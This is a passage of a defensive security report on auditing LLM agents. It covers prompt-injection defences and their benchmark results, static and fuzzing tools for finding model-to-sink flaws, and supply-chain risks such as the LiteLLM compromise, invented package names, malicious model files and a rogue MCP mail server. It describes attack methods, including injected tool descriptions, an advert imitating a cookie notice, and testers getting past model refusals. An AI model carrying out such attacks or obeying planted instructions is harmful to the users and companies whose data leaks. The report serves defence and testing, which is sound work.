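| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 59.6% / 2.8% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 45.6% / 1.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

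These figures cover only 57 tasks and 389 attack cases. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace, the environment most like the email assistant's, because its long documents often prevented agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's.

A safeguard that depends on a model's judgement can be more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Against DRIFT, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than AgentDojo's fixed attack, at 6.4% compared with 2.6% on GPT-4o-mini and 9.0% compared with 3.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues attribute such increases to the model that DRIFT uses during the run, since an attacker can try to influence it too. CaMeL's rates barely changed, because rewording an attack doesn't change where a value came from.

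All of CaMeL's recorded failures were in the travel environment, and some or all of them may be false alarms. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a planted hotel review recommended the wrong hotel. The agent booked the right one but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo recorded a successful attack because the wrong hotel's name appeared in the answer. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that never saw untrusted text. They examined the 14 attacks recorded as successful against it in the travel environment and judged that none had actually succeeded.

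CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points compared with no defence, depending on the model. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the success rate of the adaptive attack from 1.8% to 0.5% and the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. The 1.8% applies to an attacker who stopped after six rounds, while CaMeL's restrictions don't depend on how long an attacker keeps trying. Many companies would reject CaMeL on these numbers alone, but a company could reasonably reserve such a strict design for tasks that involve confidential documents and use a more flexible one elsewhere.

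Defenses can reduce task completion even more when the agent has to adapt to what it finds. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, reports that defended agents based on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than an undefended one. Ma and colleagues cite AgentDyn's results for CaMeL, which completed no tasks and let through no attacks on any model. They add that CaMeL would need extensive policies for each of the benchmark's environments. An agent that does nothing also lets through no attacks, so an attack success rate of zero means little unless the report also gives the share of tasks completed.

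Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, argue that designs that plan everything first can struggle with long tasks such as fixing software, where an agent has to read error messages and change its approach. In their alternative, one agent reads untrusted text and sends short hints to a second agent, which controls the tools. They report that this system completes many tasks and resists attacks, but its security depends on their observation that attacks on the strongest models need to be long. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the system limits the length of hints, but only testing can show whether a short hint is harmless. A better attack could change the answer.

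Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model never sees the screen, so its plan needs branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

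An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but may be able to influence which existing branch the agent follows. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. A policy could hardly prevent this, because a click at a given point on the screen might do almost anything. The mail tool is much easier to control because its code can identify the recipient.

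### What a reviewer still has to check

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a guarantee of this kind requires an explicit policy, a well-defined set of trusted components, and enforcement that no action can bypass. A developer's statement that an assistant "uses the dual-model pattern" does not show that any of these is in place.

The reviewer should first read the code to see what reaches the privileged model. The design fails if outside text gets into that model's prompt through an error message, a file name or a saved conversation. Costa and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the user's messages are trusted, so text an employee copies from a supplier's email into her request would be trusted too. The reviewer must then look for actions that bypass the policy check. For example, the nightly job that copies attachments into a shared folder may run outside the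 interpreter.

If the developers label everything in that shared folder as a trusted company document, the system will treat a stranger's attachment as trusted too. Labels for who may read a document can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a filter finds no injection in it. The guarantee would then be only as strong as the filter, and adaptive attackers have beaten many filters.

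Policies can have gaps even if each rule looks sensible. *SoK* warns that attackers may combine flows that CaMeL permits individually. For example, one rule might let the assistant save a contract in a project folder, and another might let it share that folder with a supplier.

Confidential information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the assistant emails a supplier only when a contract contains a certain clause, the email reveals that the clause exists, even if the message contains nothing from the contract. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing them would essentially require blocking every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that may read confidential data.

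Finally, the reviewer should find out how often the system asks users for approval and how they respond. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning that people have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests can tire users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful employee may miss data that an attacker has hidden in a draft with invisible characters. If the logs show that employees have approved thousands of messages in a row within a second or two each, the reviewer shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

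### Safe flows and false answers

A system that sends information only to permitted people can still send them something false. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The assistant sends the summary to the right person, and every check passes. Developers could also require the text of the message to be trusted, but then the assistant could not send summaries of outside mail.

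An agent can also make a bad decision without an attack. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could write them, so the planner received only trusted details such as dates and amounts. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. AgentDojo recorded the task as completed, and the agent had broken no rule.

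Costa and colleagues did not count attacks as successful injections if they changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. That is reasonable for a test of data flow, but a traveller who reads a planted hotel recommendation may book the hotel herself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn against treating messages to coworkers as safe, because an attacker could use one to ask the recipient to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

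The company with the email assistant could therefore have strong structural evidence that no outside message can determine who receives a document, but no evidence that the manager can rely on the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend showing users which source passages support an answer, but caution that such references are difficult to make robust and that users may ignore them if checking becomes tedious.

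## Analysing the code around the model

Restrictions on what the email assistant can do are useful only if no code bypasses them. The nightly job that copies attachments, for example, might do so. Security engineers use programs to search for such dangerous paths, because an application's code can be too long to read line by line. The five open-source agents that Lv and colleagues audited have between 38,000 and 386,000 lines each. Searching code this way without running it is called static analysis.

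One common form is taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted data can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. Engineers call the place where untrusted data enters a program a source, and the sensitive operation a sink. Data from a source, and anything the program computes from it, is tainted until it passes through a sanitiser. A sanitiser is code that makes data safe for a particular sink, for example by rejecting anything except a whole number.

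### From a question to a database query

Suppose the company lets the email assistant answer questions from its orders database. An employee asks, "How many of this supplier's deliveries were late last month?" A reviewer can follow her question through the code:

1. The web server receives the question and stores it in a variable. This is the source, because the developers can't know what a user will type.
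2. The application copies the question into a prompt that describes the database and asks for a query. The prompt is now tainted.
3. The application sends the prompt to the model, which returns a database query as text.
4. The application removes any formatting around the query.
5. The application passes the query to a function that runs it on the database. This function is the sink.

The query is harmless, and the database returns the number four. But the path has no sanitiser, so the application would also have run a query that read salaries or deleted orders if the model had written one. Researchers call this weakness prompt-to-SQL injection, after SQL, the usual language for database queries. Keeping the user's data separate from the command doesn't help, because the model writes the command. The developers could have the model return only a supplier's name and a month, which the application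 would insert as data into a query written by a programmer. They could also use a database account that can read the orders table and nothing else.

Early research concentrated on particular sinks. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Pedro and colleagues demonstrated prompt-to-SQL injection by manually testing five real applications. Another project, LLMSmith, used a simple static analysis followed by testing to check 11 frameworks and 50 applications for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.

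Simple static analysis can be very inaccurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, ran LLMSmith on 20 agents and got 10 real flaws and 332 false alarms. In many of the false alarms, the attacker couldn't control the data that reached the sink, or a sanitiser that LLMSmith didn't recognise had made the data safe. LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws, 16 because its list of sinks had only three functions and nine because Python programs often decide which function to call at runtime.

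### What a model call does to the trace

Even a careful static analysis loses the path at step 3. An analyser follows data through a function by reading the function's code and working out which inputs can affect the output, but a call to a model has no such code to read. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, do not mark the model's answer as a source, so they miss any path that runs through it.

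One remedy is to treat every answer as tainted. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs, each made up of data that a program inserts into a prompt and a sink in the same program. In 110 of the pairs, human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the data could influence what reached the sink. Treating every answer as tainted found all 110 but also raised false alarms on the other 243.

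The paper's own method, PRISM, has two steps. First, three language models compare the inserted data with the output of a sample run and label whether the data was copied, summarised, reduced to a yes or no, or ignored. If the data left no trace in the output, PRISM drops the pair. Otherwise, another language model reads the code and judges whether the output can reach the sink. The best version found 94% of the dangerous pairs, and 73% of its warnings were correct. The second step probably produced most of the improvement, since only 7% of the inserted data left no trace in a larger collection of 8,119 examples.

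The labels can help a reviewer decide what to examine first. About 85% of the pairs in which the model wrote program code were dangerous, compared with none of the 11 in which it wrote a general summary. But a label describes what the model did with an ordinary value, and an attacker could replace that value with an instruction. Four of the 30 pairs labelled "ignored" were dangerous. To support a claim that no outside message can cause a certain effect, a reviewer should treat the model's whole answer as tainted if any part of the prompt is, as FIDES does when it runs an agent.

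### Scanning code and configuration

The quickest tools look for suspicious patterns without establishing that an attacker could exploit them. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents one that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files. It searches for tainted data that reaches a sink, passwords and access keys left in files, and excessive privileges. It also checks the settings for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. For the email assistant, it might report that a connected tool can read every file on the server, which a developer can confirm and correct without tracing any data.

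Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. In the orders example, one function might receive the question and another might run the query, so neither would contain the whole path. Agent Audit partly compensates by treating a function's inputs and any answer from a model as tainted. It could therefore flag the function that runs the query, but it could also flag a similar function that only receives safe values.

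Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 for code inside a tool and 0.55 for other code. If it recognises a sanitiser, it multiplies the score by 0.2. That would lower a typical finding in a tool from 0.90 to 0.18, and it suppresses anything below 0.30. Agent Audit counts type checks as sanitisers, so checking that a query is text could hide a real flaw, even though the check does nothing to make the query safe.

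The output is a list of findings linked to lines of code or configuration settings. Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines in under a second, so developers can run it after every change. On a set of 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 and raised no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves, and more than half of the flaws were exposed credentials or faulty MCP settings. Semgrep found only one of these. The result mainly shows that Agent Audit checks for types of flaws that general scanners don't cover.

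### Following the model's output across the program

TaintP2X traces longer paths, from the point where a model's answer enters the program to a sink that may be several functions away. He and colleagues compiled a list of 97 functions that programs commonly use to call models, and 236 that count as sinks. A language model identifies further sources in developers' own wrappers around the standard calls. TaintP2X traces forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and keeps the paths where the two traces meet.

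Next, a language model discards paths that it classifies as harmless. It drops a path if the developers wrote the entire prompt in advance, because users then cannot influence the answer. It also drops a path if a sanitiser on it looks adequate, although adequacy can be hard to judge. In one application that ran code written by its model, the developers had blocked a list of dangerous functions. The list was incomplete, and He and colleagues used a function missing from it to write a file to the server. They recommend allowing only a short list of safe functions, or running the code in isolation.

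TaintP2X detected 27 of 35 known flaws. In a scan of 4,772 popular Python projects, the tracing produced 263 candidates, 95 of them real. After the language model discarded the paths it classified as harmless, 114 candidates remained, 78 of them real. That is 17 fewer real findings, although the paper reports only four real flaws among the discarded candidates. Developers confirmed seven of the 40 issues that He and colleagues reported to them. Some of the others may be real flaws that nobody has looked at yet, but a static finding alone does not show whether a flaw is real.

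Most of the paths in the scan led to functions that run code or commands, and very few involved email. A company worried about leaked documents would need to add its own mail-sending function to the list of sinks and its recipient check to the list of sanitisers. Any path from the model to the mail function that bypasses the check would then be a possible breach. The architecture review supplies these lists, because a general tool can't identify which of a company's operations are sensitive.

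### Running the application to confirm a path

AgentFuzz, built by Liu and colleagues, tests whether a suspected path works in practice. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and checks for signs of a fault. Most fuzzers change inputs more or less at random, which is unlikely to produce a sentence that makes a model choose a particular tool, so AgentFuzz uses the application's code to guide its choice of sentences. It needs the source code and a running copy of the application that someone has set up to record which functions run.

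AgentFuzz finds the sinks and traces back through the functions that lead to them. A language model uses the names of these functions to write a request that might reach the sink. For example, if the path runs through a calculator tool, the request might be to work out a sum. AgentFuzz sends the request and scores it by how close the program came to the sink and how similar the functions that ran were to the intended ones. It then revises the most promising requests. If the program's model chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz changes the wording, and if the code rejected the data, it calculates what data the code would accept. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test value and checks whether that value arrives. The output is a request that developers can replay.

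AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 20 agents with a total of 828 sinks, and raised no false alarms. Twenty-three of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A harmless test value may get through where a harmful one would not, so Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34. In 14 cases they first had to get past the model's own refusals or the developers' instructions to it, so those instructions were not a dependable safeguard.

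Liu and colleagues report a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, but they measured it against a list of 35 flaws, almost all of which were listed because AgentFuzz had found them. Their manual check of 83 sinks where AgentFuzz had reported no flaw is more informative. An attacker couldn't influence the data at 78 of these sinks, effective sanitisers protected four, and one had a real flaw. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws among the nearly 800 sinks where it reported none. Because the sample contained only one flaw, the true number could easily be two or forty.

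AgentFuzz missed that flaw because it tests one message at a time, and the application stored text from one message and used it only after a second. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that arise across several tools. In one example, an agent searches the web for a software fix, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run a stranger's code. ChainFuzzer works backwards from a sink and connects tools when the output of one could become the input of another, either directly or through a file or database. It confirmed 365 flaws in 20 agents, and 302 of them required more than one tool. A company could use the same idea to check whether an attachment that the nightly job saves can later influence another employee's session.

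Guided testing can also look for other kinds of harm. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) applies it to requests that make an agent use excessive computing resources, and reports 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents. *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps* (Sen and Liu, 2026) proposes using static analysis to find where different users' data overlaps in applications that serve many people, then refining the analysis by testing the running program.

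### Combining a graph of the application with tests

AgentLens, by Lv and colleagues, combines the two kinds of evidence. It builds a graph from the code and configuration files, showing the application's parts and how they call each other and exchange data. The graph resembles the data-flow diagram from an architecture review, but because it comes from the code, it can include connections that the developers forgot to draw.

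AgentLens then marks suspected weaknesses on the graph. Some come from public reports of flaws in similar components, and others from an AI coding agent that searches the application for ten kinds of risk. AgentLens also marks safeguards, such as input checks and requests for the user's approval. It then looks for paths from the places where outside content can enter to operations such as running code or writing files. It removes near-duplicate paths and ranks the rest, giving priority to short paths with severe weaknesses.

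For each path, a language model writes a test of up to five messages that resembles an ordinary task, since some operations become available only partway through a task. AgentLens runs the test on a copy of the application with its safeguards switched on. It checks for violations using conditions set before the audit, and security experts review the findings.

In the five agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), AgentLens marked 535 parts of the code as possibly weak. These led to 70 paths, and the tests confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, or 62.86% of the number of paths. The ratio ranged from 8 vulnerabilities for 19 paths in Aider to 12 for 12 in Goose. An audit took about 40 minutes on average. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have CVE identifiers so far. Six of these are code injection, and two let an agent read or change files outside its permitted folder.

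An outsider cannot always exploit a confirmed vulnerability alone. In Aider, for example, the code that fetches web pages does not check whether an address belongs to an internal service. Aider asks the user to approve the request, but this step does not check the address either. In the test that confirmed this flaw, a project file supplied the internal address, and the user's message then asked Aider to fetch it. A real attacker would have to persuade the user to make and approve that request. Developers reading a vulnerability report should therefore check which messages the tester wrote on the user's behalf.

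Lv and colleagues also measured how much AgentLens misses. It found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model it used, found at most two of them without the graph and tests. When they repeated the test-writing stage five times on Aider, AgentLens confirmed seven vulnerabilities in four of the runs and eight in the other, so a single run can miss a vulnerability that another would find. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five agents.

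### Comparing the tools

The authors of each tool have compared it with others. The table gives the number of real flaws each tool found.

| Comparison by | Tested on | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 42 known flaws | Agent Audit 40, Bandit 11, Semgrep 10 |
| He and colleagues | 35 known flaws | TaintP2X 27, LLMSmith 17, AgentFuzz 7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 agents | AgentFuzz 34, LLMSmith 10 |
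| Lv and colleagues | Langflow | AgentLens 11, AgentFuzz 3, Agent Audit 0 |
| Lv and colleagues | Aider | AgentLens 8, Agent Audit 3, AgentFuzz 0 |

In every row, the paper's own tool comes first. People naturally test a tool on the problems they built it to solve, so this doesn't mean that anyone cheated. The order of the other tools changes from one comparison to another. AgentFuzz easily beat LLMSmith in the AgentFuzz paper but lost to it in the TaintP2X paper, partly because AgentFuzz could analyse only 12 of the 35 cases there. Agent Audit found almost everything in its own test set but had no confirmed findings in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Its reports there included harmless dummy access keys in test files.

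According to its abstract, AgentLens detects 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities as AgentFuzz. That figure comes from Langflow alone, and the second comparison covers only one more application, Aider. AgentFuzz did better than Agent Audit on Langflow and worse on Aider, so a company that can afford to run several tools has a reason to do so. It should still allow for what all of them leave out, such as known flaws in third-party packages and most of what happens in the user's browser.

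### When a test fails to confirm a fault

Static analysis identifies possible faults, and running the application confirms some of them. If a test fails to confirm a fault, the path may be unreachable, a safeguard may have blocked it, or the test may have been too weak. On Aider, AgentFuzz identified 44 sinks, but none of the 30 requests it generated reached one. The other two tools did find real flaws in the same program.

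The model may also have prevented the fault from showing. Xu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to reproduce the prompt-injection flaws that OpenClaw's developers had already closed. They could reproduce only six, and they attribute the other failures to the models' safety training. Since a company may later switch to a less resistant model, developers should probably add a simple check wherever a static tool reports a plausible path, without waiting for a successful attack.

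None of these methods can show that an application has no faults left. A static analysis that followed every possible path and found none to the mail function would prove that tainted data can't reach it, but real analysers miss paths when a program chooses which functions to call while running, and they check only for sinks on their lists. Developers can make a narrower claim easier to prove by giving a single function the credentials for sending mail and putting the recipient check inside it. The reviewer then has to examine that function and confirm that no other code can obtain the credentials, which is much less work than tracing every path through the application.

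## Auditing packages, model files and connected tools

Most of the code behind the email assistant comes from other people. Its developers' program calls ready-made packages, which call further packages, and the search may use a small downloaded model. A dependency is any package, model, dataset or service that an application uses but its developers did not make. Moia and colleagues mention that problems with ChatGPT's open-source dependencies leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details. A review of only OpenAI's own code could easily have missed these problems.

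### How a dependency audit works

The auditor first lists every dependency, including those that other dependencies install automatically. For the email assistant, the list covers the packages, any downloaded models and the data used to adapt them, the connected tools, and the service that supplies the main model. It should also include the programs that build and test the application, because an attacker can also get in through them.

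The developers then pin each dependency to an exact version, so that rebuilding the application can't bring in a newer one unnoticed. They can also record each file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, and reject any copy whose hash differs.

Once the versions are fixed, the auditor can look them up in databases of known flaws. For example, NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists a flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building language model applications. Two LangChain functions that convert data into a storable form did not neutralise user data that resembled LangChain's own objects, so LangChain could treat that data as a genuine object when an application loaded it again. The flaw affects versions before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. If the email assistant uses version 1.2.4, a program that compares version numbers will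 flag it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw could leak access keys. It also described another LangChain flaw that exposed files, and a flaw in LangChain's companion LangGraph that let attackers manipulate database queries.

A match shows that the flawed code is present, but the assistant may never run it. The auditor therefore checks reachability, that is, whether the application calls the flawed functions and whether an outsider can influence the data they receive. If the assistant uses the two functions to save conversations and later load them, the flaw is urgent. Searching the assistant's code for the functions' names isn't enough, because another LangChain function might call them.

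Severity scores don't show whether an attacker can reach a flaw in a particular application, and sources can disagree about the scores. The Hacker News gives the LangChain flaw 9.3 out of 10, while NVD's component ratings produce 8.2 under the standard formula. If a fixed version exists, installing it usually takes less work than proving that nobody can reach the flaw.

The auditor also verifies where each file came from. Many projects publish hashes or digital signatures for their releases. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, so the auditor can rely on it only if the project alone still controls the key.

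The auditor has to repeat these steps whenever a dependency changes, and has to repeat the database search even when no dependency has changed. NVD received the LangChain entry on 23 December 2025, so an audit completed the day before would have found no match there. NIST added the machine-readable version ranges on 13 January 2026, so a tool that relied on them alone would have missed the flaw for another three weeks.

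### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of an application's dependencies. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover AI. CycloneDX records a model as a component with a name, version, identifier and licence. It can also hold information from the model's documentation, such as training datasets, evaluation results and limitations, along with links to source code and papers. SPDX's AI profile has similar fields, plus fields for energy use, safety risks and whether training involved sensitive personal information.

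Many of these fields are empty in practice. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The tool scores each record out of 100 by the share of fields filled in, giving the most weight to the model's documentation, and deducts points if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

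| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The two zeros probably reflect the tool more than the models. Many publishers state a model's intended use, so a tool that found no such statement in nearly 98,000 cases may be unable to extract one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may influence which fields appear. A filled field can also be useless, since almost every record had a description but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

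Matching against vulnerability databases depends mostly on the name and version, which were always present. The gaps matter more when someone discovers malicious text in a public dataset and a company wants to know whether its model was trained on it. For about three models in five, the record would not help. Each record also covers only a single model, so an inventory of the email assistant needs to include its packages and tool servers as well.

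### The LiteLLM compromise

Matching works for flaws already reported, but an attacker who takes over a trusted package can do damage before any report exists. This happened to LiteLLM, a package that lets an application use many models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They contained code to steal passwords and access keys.

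According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker seems to have bypassed the project's release process and uploaded the packages directly. The project's public source code remained clean. The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their release process. An inventory that left out build tools would have omitted Trivy, the most likely entry point.

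The malicious versions reached people who had installed LiteLLM without pinning a version. They also reached some people who used an agent framework or other package that installed LiteLLM automatically. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours later. The discovery owed a lot to luck. Trend Micro reports that a bug in the malicious code started processes endlessly, which crashed victims' machines. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

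Reachability also means something different when a package is malicious, because the package can compromise an application that never calls it. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out that installing version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM was enough to trigger the malicious code. The public database OSV now lists exactly the two affected versions, so a company can search its old builds for them. If it finds one, it should replace every password and key on the affected machines, as LiteLLM advised, without waiting to find out whether the code ran.

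Checking the origin of the packages could have exposed the attack, because their contents did not match the public source code. LiteLLM later made this comparison for 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images, and all matched. It has also begun signing its container images, which makes an unauthorised upload easier to spot if users check the signatures and the attacker hasn't stolen the signing key.

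A company could also have avoided the malicious versions by waiting a day before installing new releases. But waiting also postpones repairs such as the one for the LangChain flaw, so it seems sensible to delay routine updates but not security fixes.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist when they write code. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

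Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, name software packages that do not exist. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions. Churilov then looked up the unfamiliar names in the live Python and JavaScript registries, using two methods on two separate days. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned did not exist at the time.

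Churilov's test reused questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who in 2024 found that commercial models invented package names at an average rate of 5.2% and open models at 21.7%. In Churilov's test, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 did no worse than the commercial models. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low. The models also answered from memory, and a coding agent that searches the registry before recommending a package might do better.

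All five models invented 104 of the same package names. A single malicious package could therefore reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the names.

So far, few people seem to be exploiting this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered as packages within roughly six months. At least one contained malware, but researchers or defenders who wanted to block attackers may have registered others. Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public and found no sign that this led to more registrations, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

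Checking that a recommended package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for coding models that run on a user's own machine. Half of the names the detector flagged already belonged to registered packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The developers of the email assistant should also check a package's age, publisher and source code, and preferably find its name in the official documentation of the project they want.

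### Model files that can run code

A company that rents its main model may still download smaller ones, for example to help the assistant find relevant messages. Some model file formats can contain instructions as well as weights. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code-based formats from data-based ones. The best-known code-based format is pickle, which stores steps for rebuilding Python objects. Those steps can import and call functions, so loading a stranger's pickle file can mean running the stranger's program.

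Data-based formats such as Safetensors and GGUF allow only predefined kinds of data, so the file has no place for instructions that run when it is loaded. These formats do not protect against a flaw in the program that reads the file, or against separate code that comes with the model.

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular collections of model files created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face scans such files, but its labels are often inconclusive. About a third of the 8,859 files with a result were labelled "caution".

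Developers can use a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. This can also block harmless models. PickleBall, for example, failed to load 51 of 252 in its own evaluation. Developers can instead scan the file before loading it, and several recent studies have tested how well that works.

The first three columns of figures in the table come from Qin and colleagues, who tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Their error rates exclude files that a scanner could not process. The last column comes from Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). They scanned 145,000 public models and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face.

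| Scanner | Files it could process | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Share of the 41 malicious models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 80% |

PickleScan caught every malicious model in one study but missed nearly half in the other. The studies used different collections, and Ali and Case included formats other than pickle, which PickleScan was not built to handle. *DITTO* presents a new scanner that processed every file, found all 92 malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but the scanner's designers also assembled the test.

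*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a scanner can look better than it is. In a test on 135 groups of artificial files, ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave them for only 67 groups. It failed to finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious groups. Another scanner, ModelAudit, detected all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. Those alarms had some basis, because the harmless files used custom steps that could have run code. Auditors should therefore treat an unfinished scan as a failed one.

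File scanners can also miss malicious files in formats other than pickle. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), one of the scanners Hugging Face uses flagged none of the malicious test files, most of which were in other formats.

Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model in a controlled process, records the requests that the model's code makes to the operating system, and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. It raised no false alarms on an independent set of files. One malicious model that it found would have given an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and people had downloaded that model 108 times in the three days since its upload. ModelShield cannot detect code that stays inactive during the test. The 41 models cannot be used to estimate how much it misses, because it found all of them itself.

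Malicious models are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them even when a scanner's error rate is low. Ali and Case found about four malicious models per 10,000 on Hugging Face. If a company screened 10,000 models with a scanner that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, it would have to examine about 70 false alarms. For most companies, it would be simpler to use data-based formats where available and scan only the remaining models.

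### Connected tool servers

The company might give the email assistant a ready-made mail tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). As *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) explains, a tool on an MCP server typically has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool. The tool's developer writes this description, which enters the prompt whenever the tool is available and could contain instructions unrelated to the tool. A reviewer should therefore read it as carefully as the code.

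Agent Audit, a scanner by Zhang and colleagues, connects to a running server, lists its tools and checks them without running any. It searches the tools' descriptions for text meant to override the model's instructions or influence its use of other tools. It also looks for tools whose names closely resemble those on another server.

Developers can add optional safety annotations to a tool, for instance to mark it as read-only. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools omitted such annotations. An annotation is only the developer's own statement, so the reviewer has to check it against the code.

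A review also goes out of date quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn or deprecated another 22.1%. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the programs that connect to these servers did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Someone who controls a server could therefore pass a security review with a harmless description and replace it afterwards. Because most changes are legitimate, alerts without details would soon become a nuisance. Reviewers need to see exactly what has changed since the approved version.

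One documented case involved the kind of tool that the email assistant needs. Postmark, a company that sends email on behalf of other businesses, warned that an impostor had published a package called postmark-mcp. The first 15 versions built up trust, and version 1.0.16 began secretly blind-copying users' emails to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. The package's history would therefore have shown that the trust rested on two days of releases.

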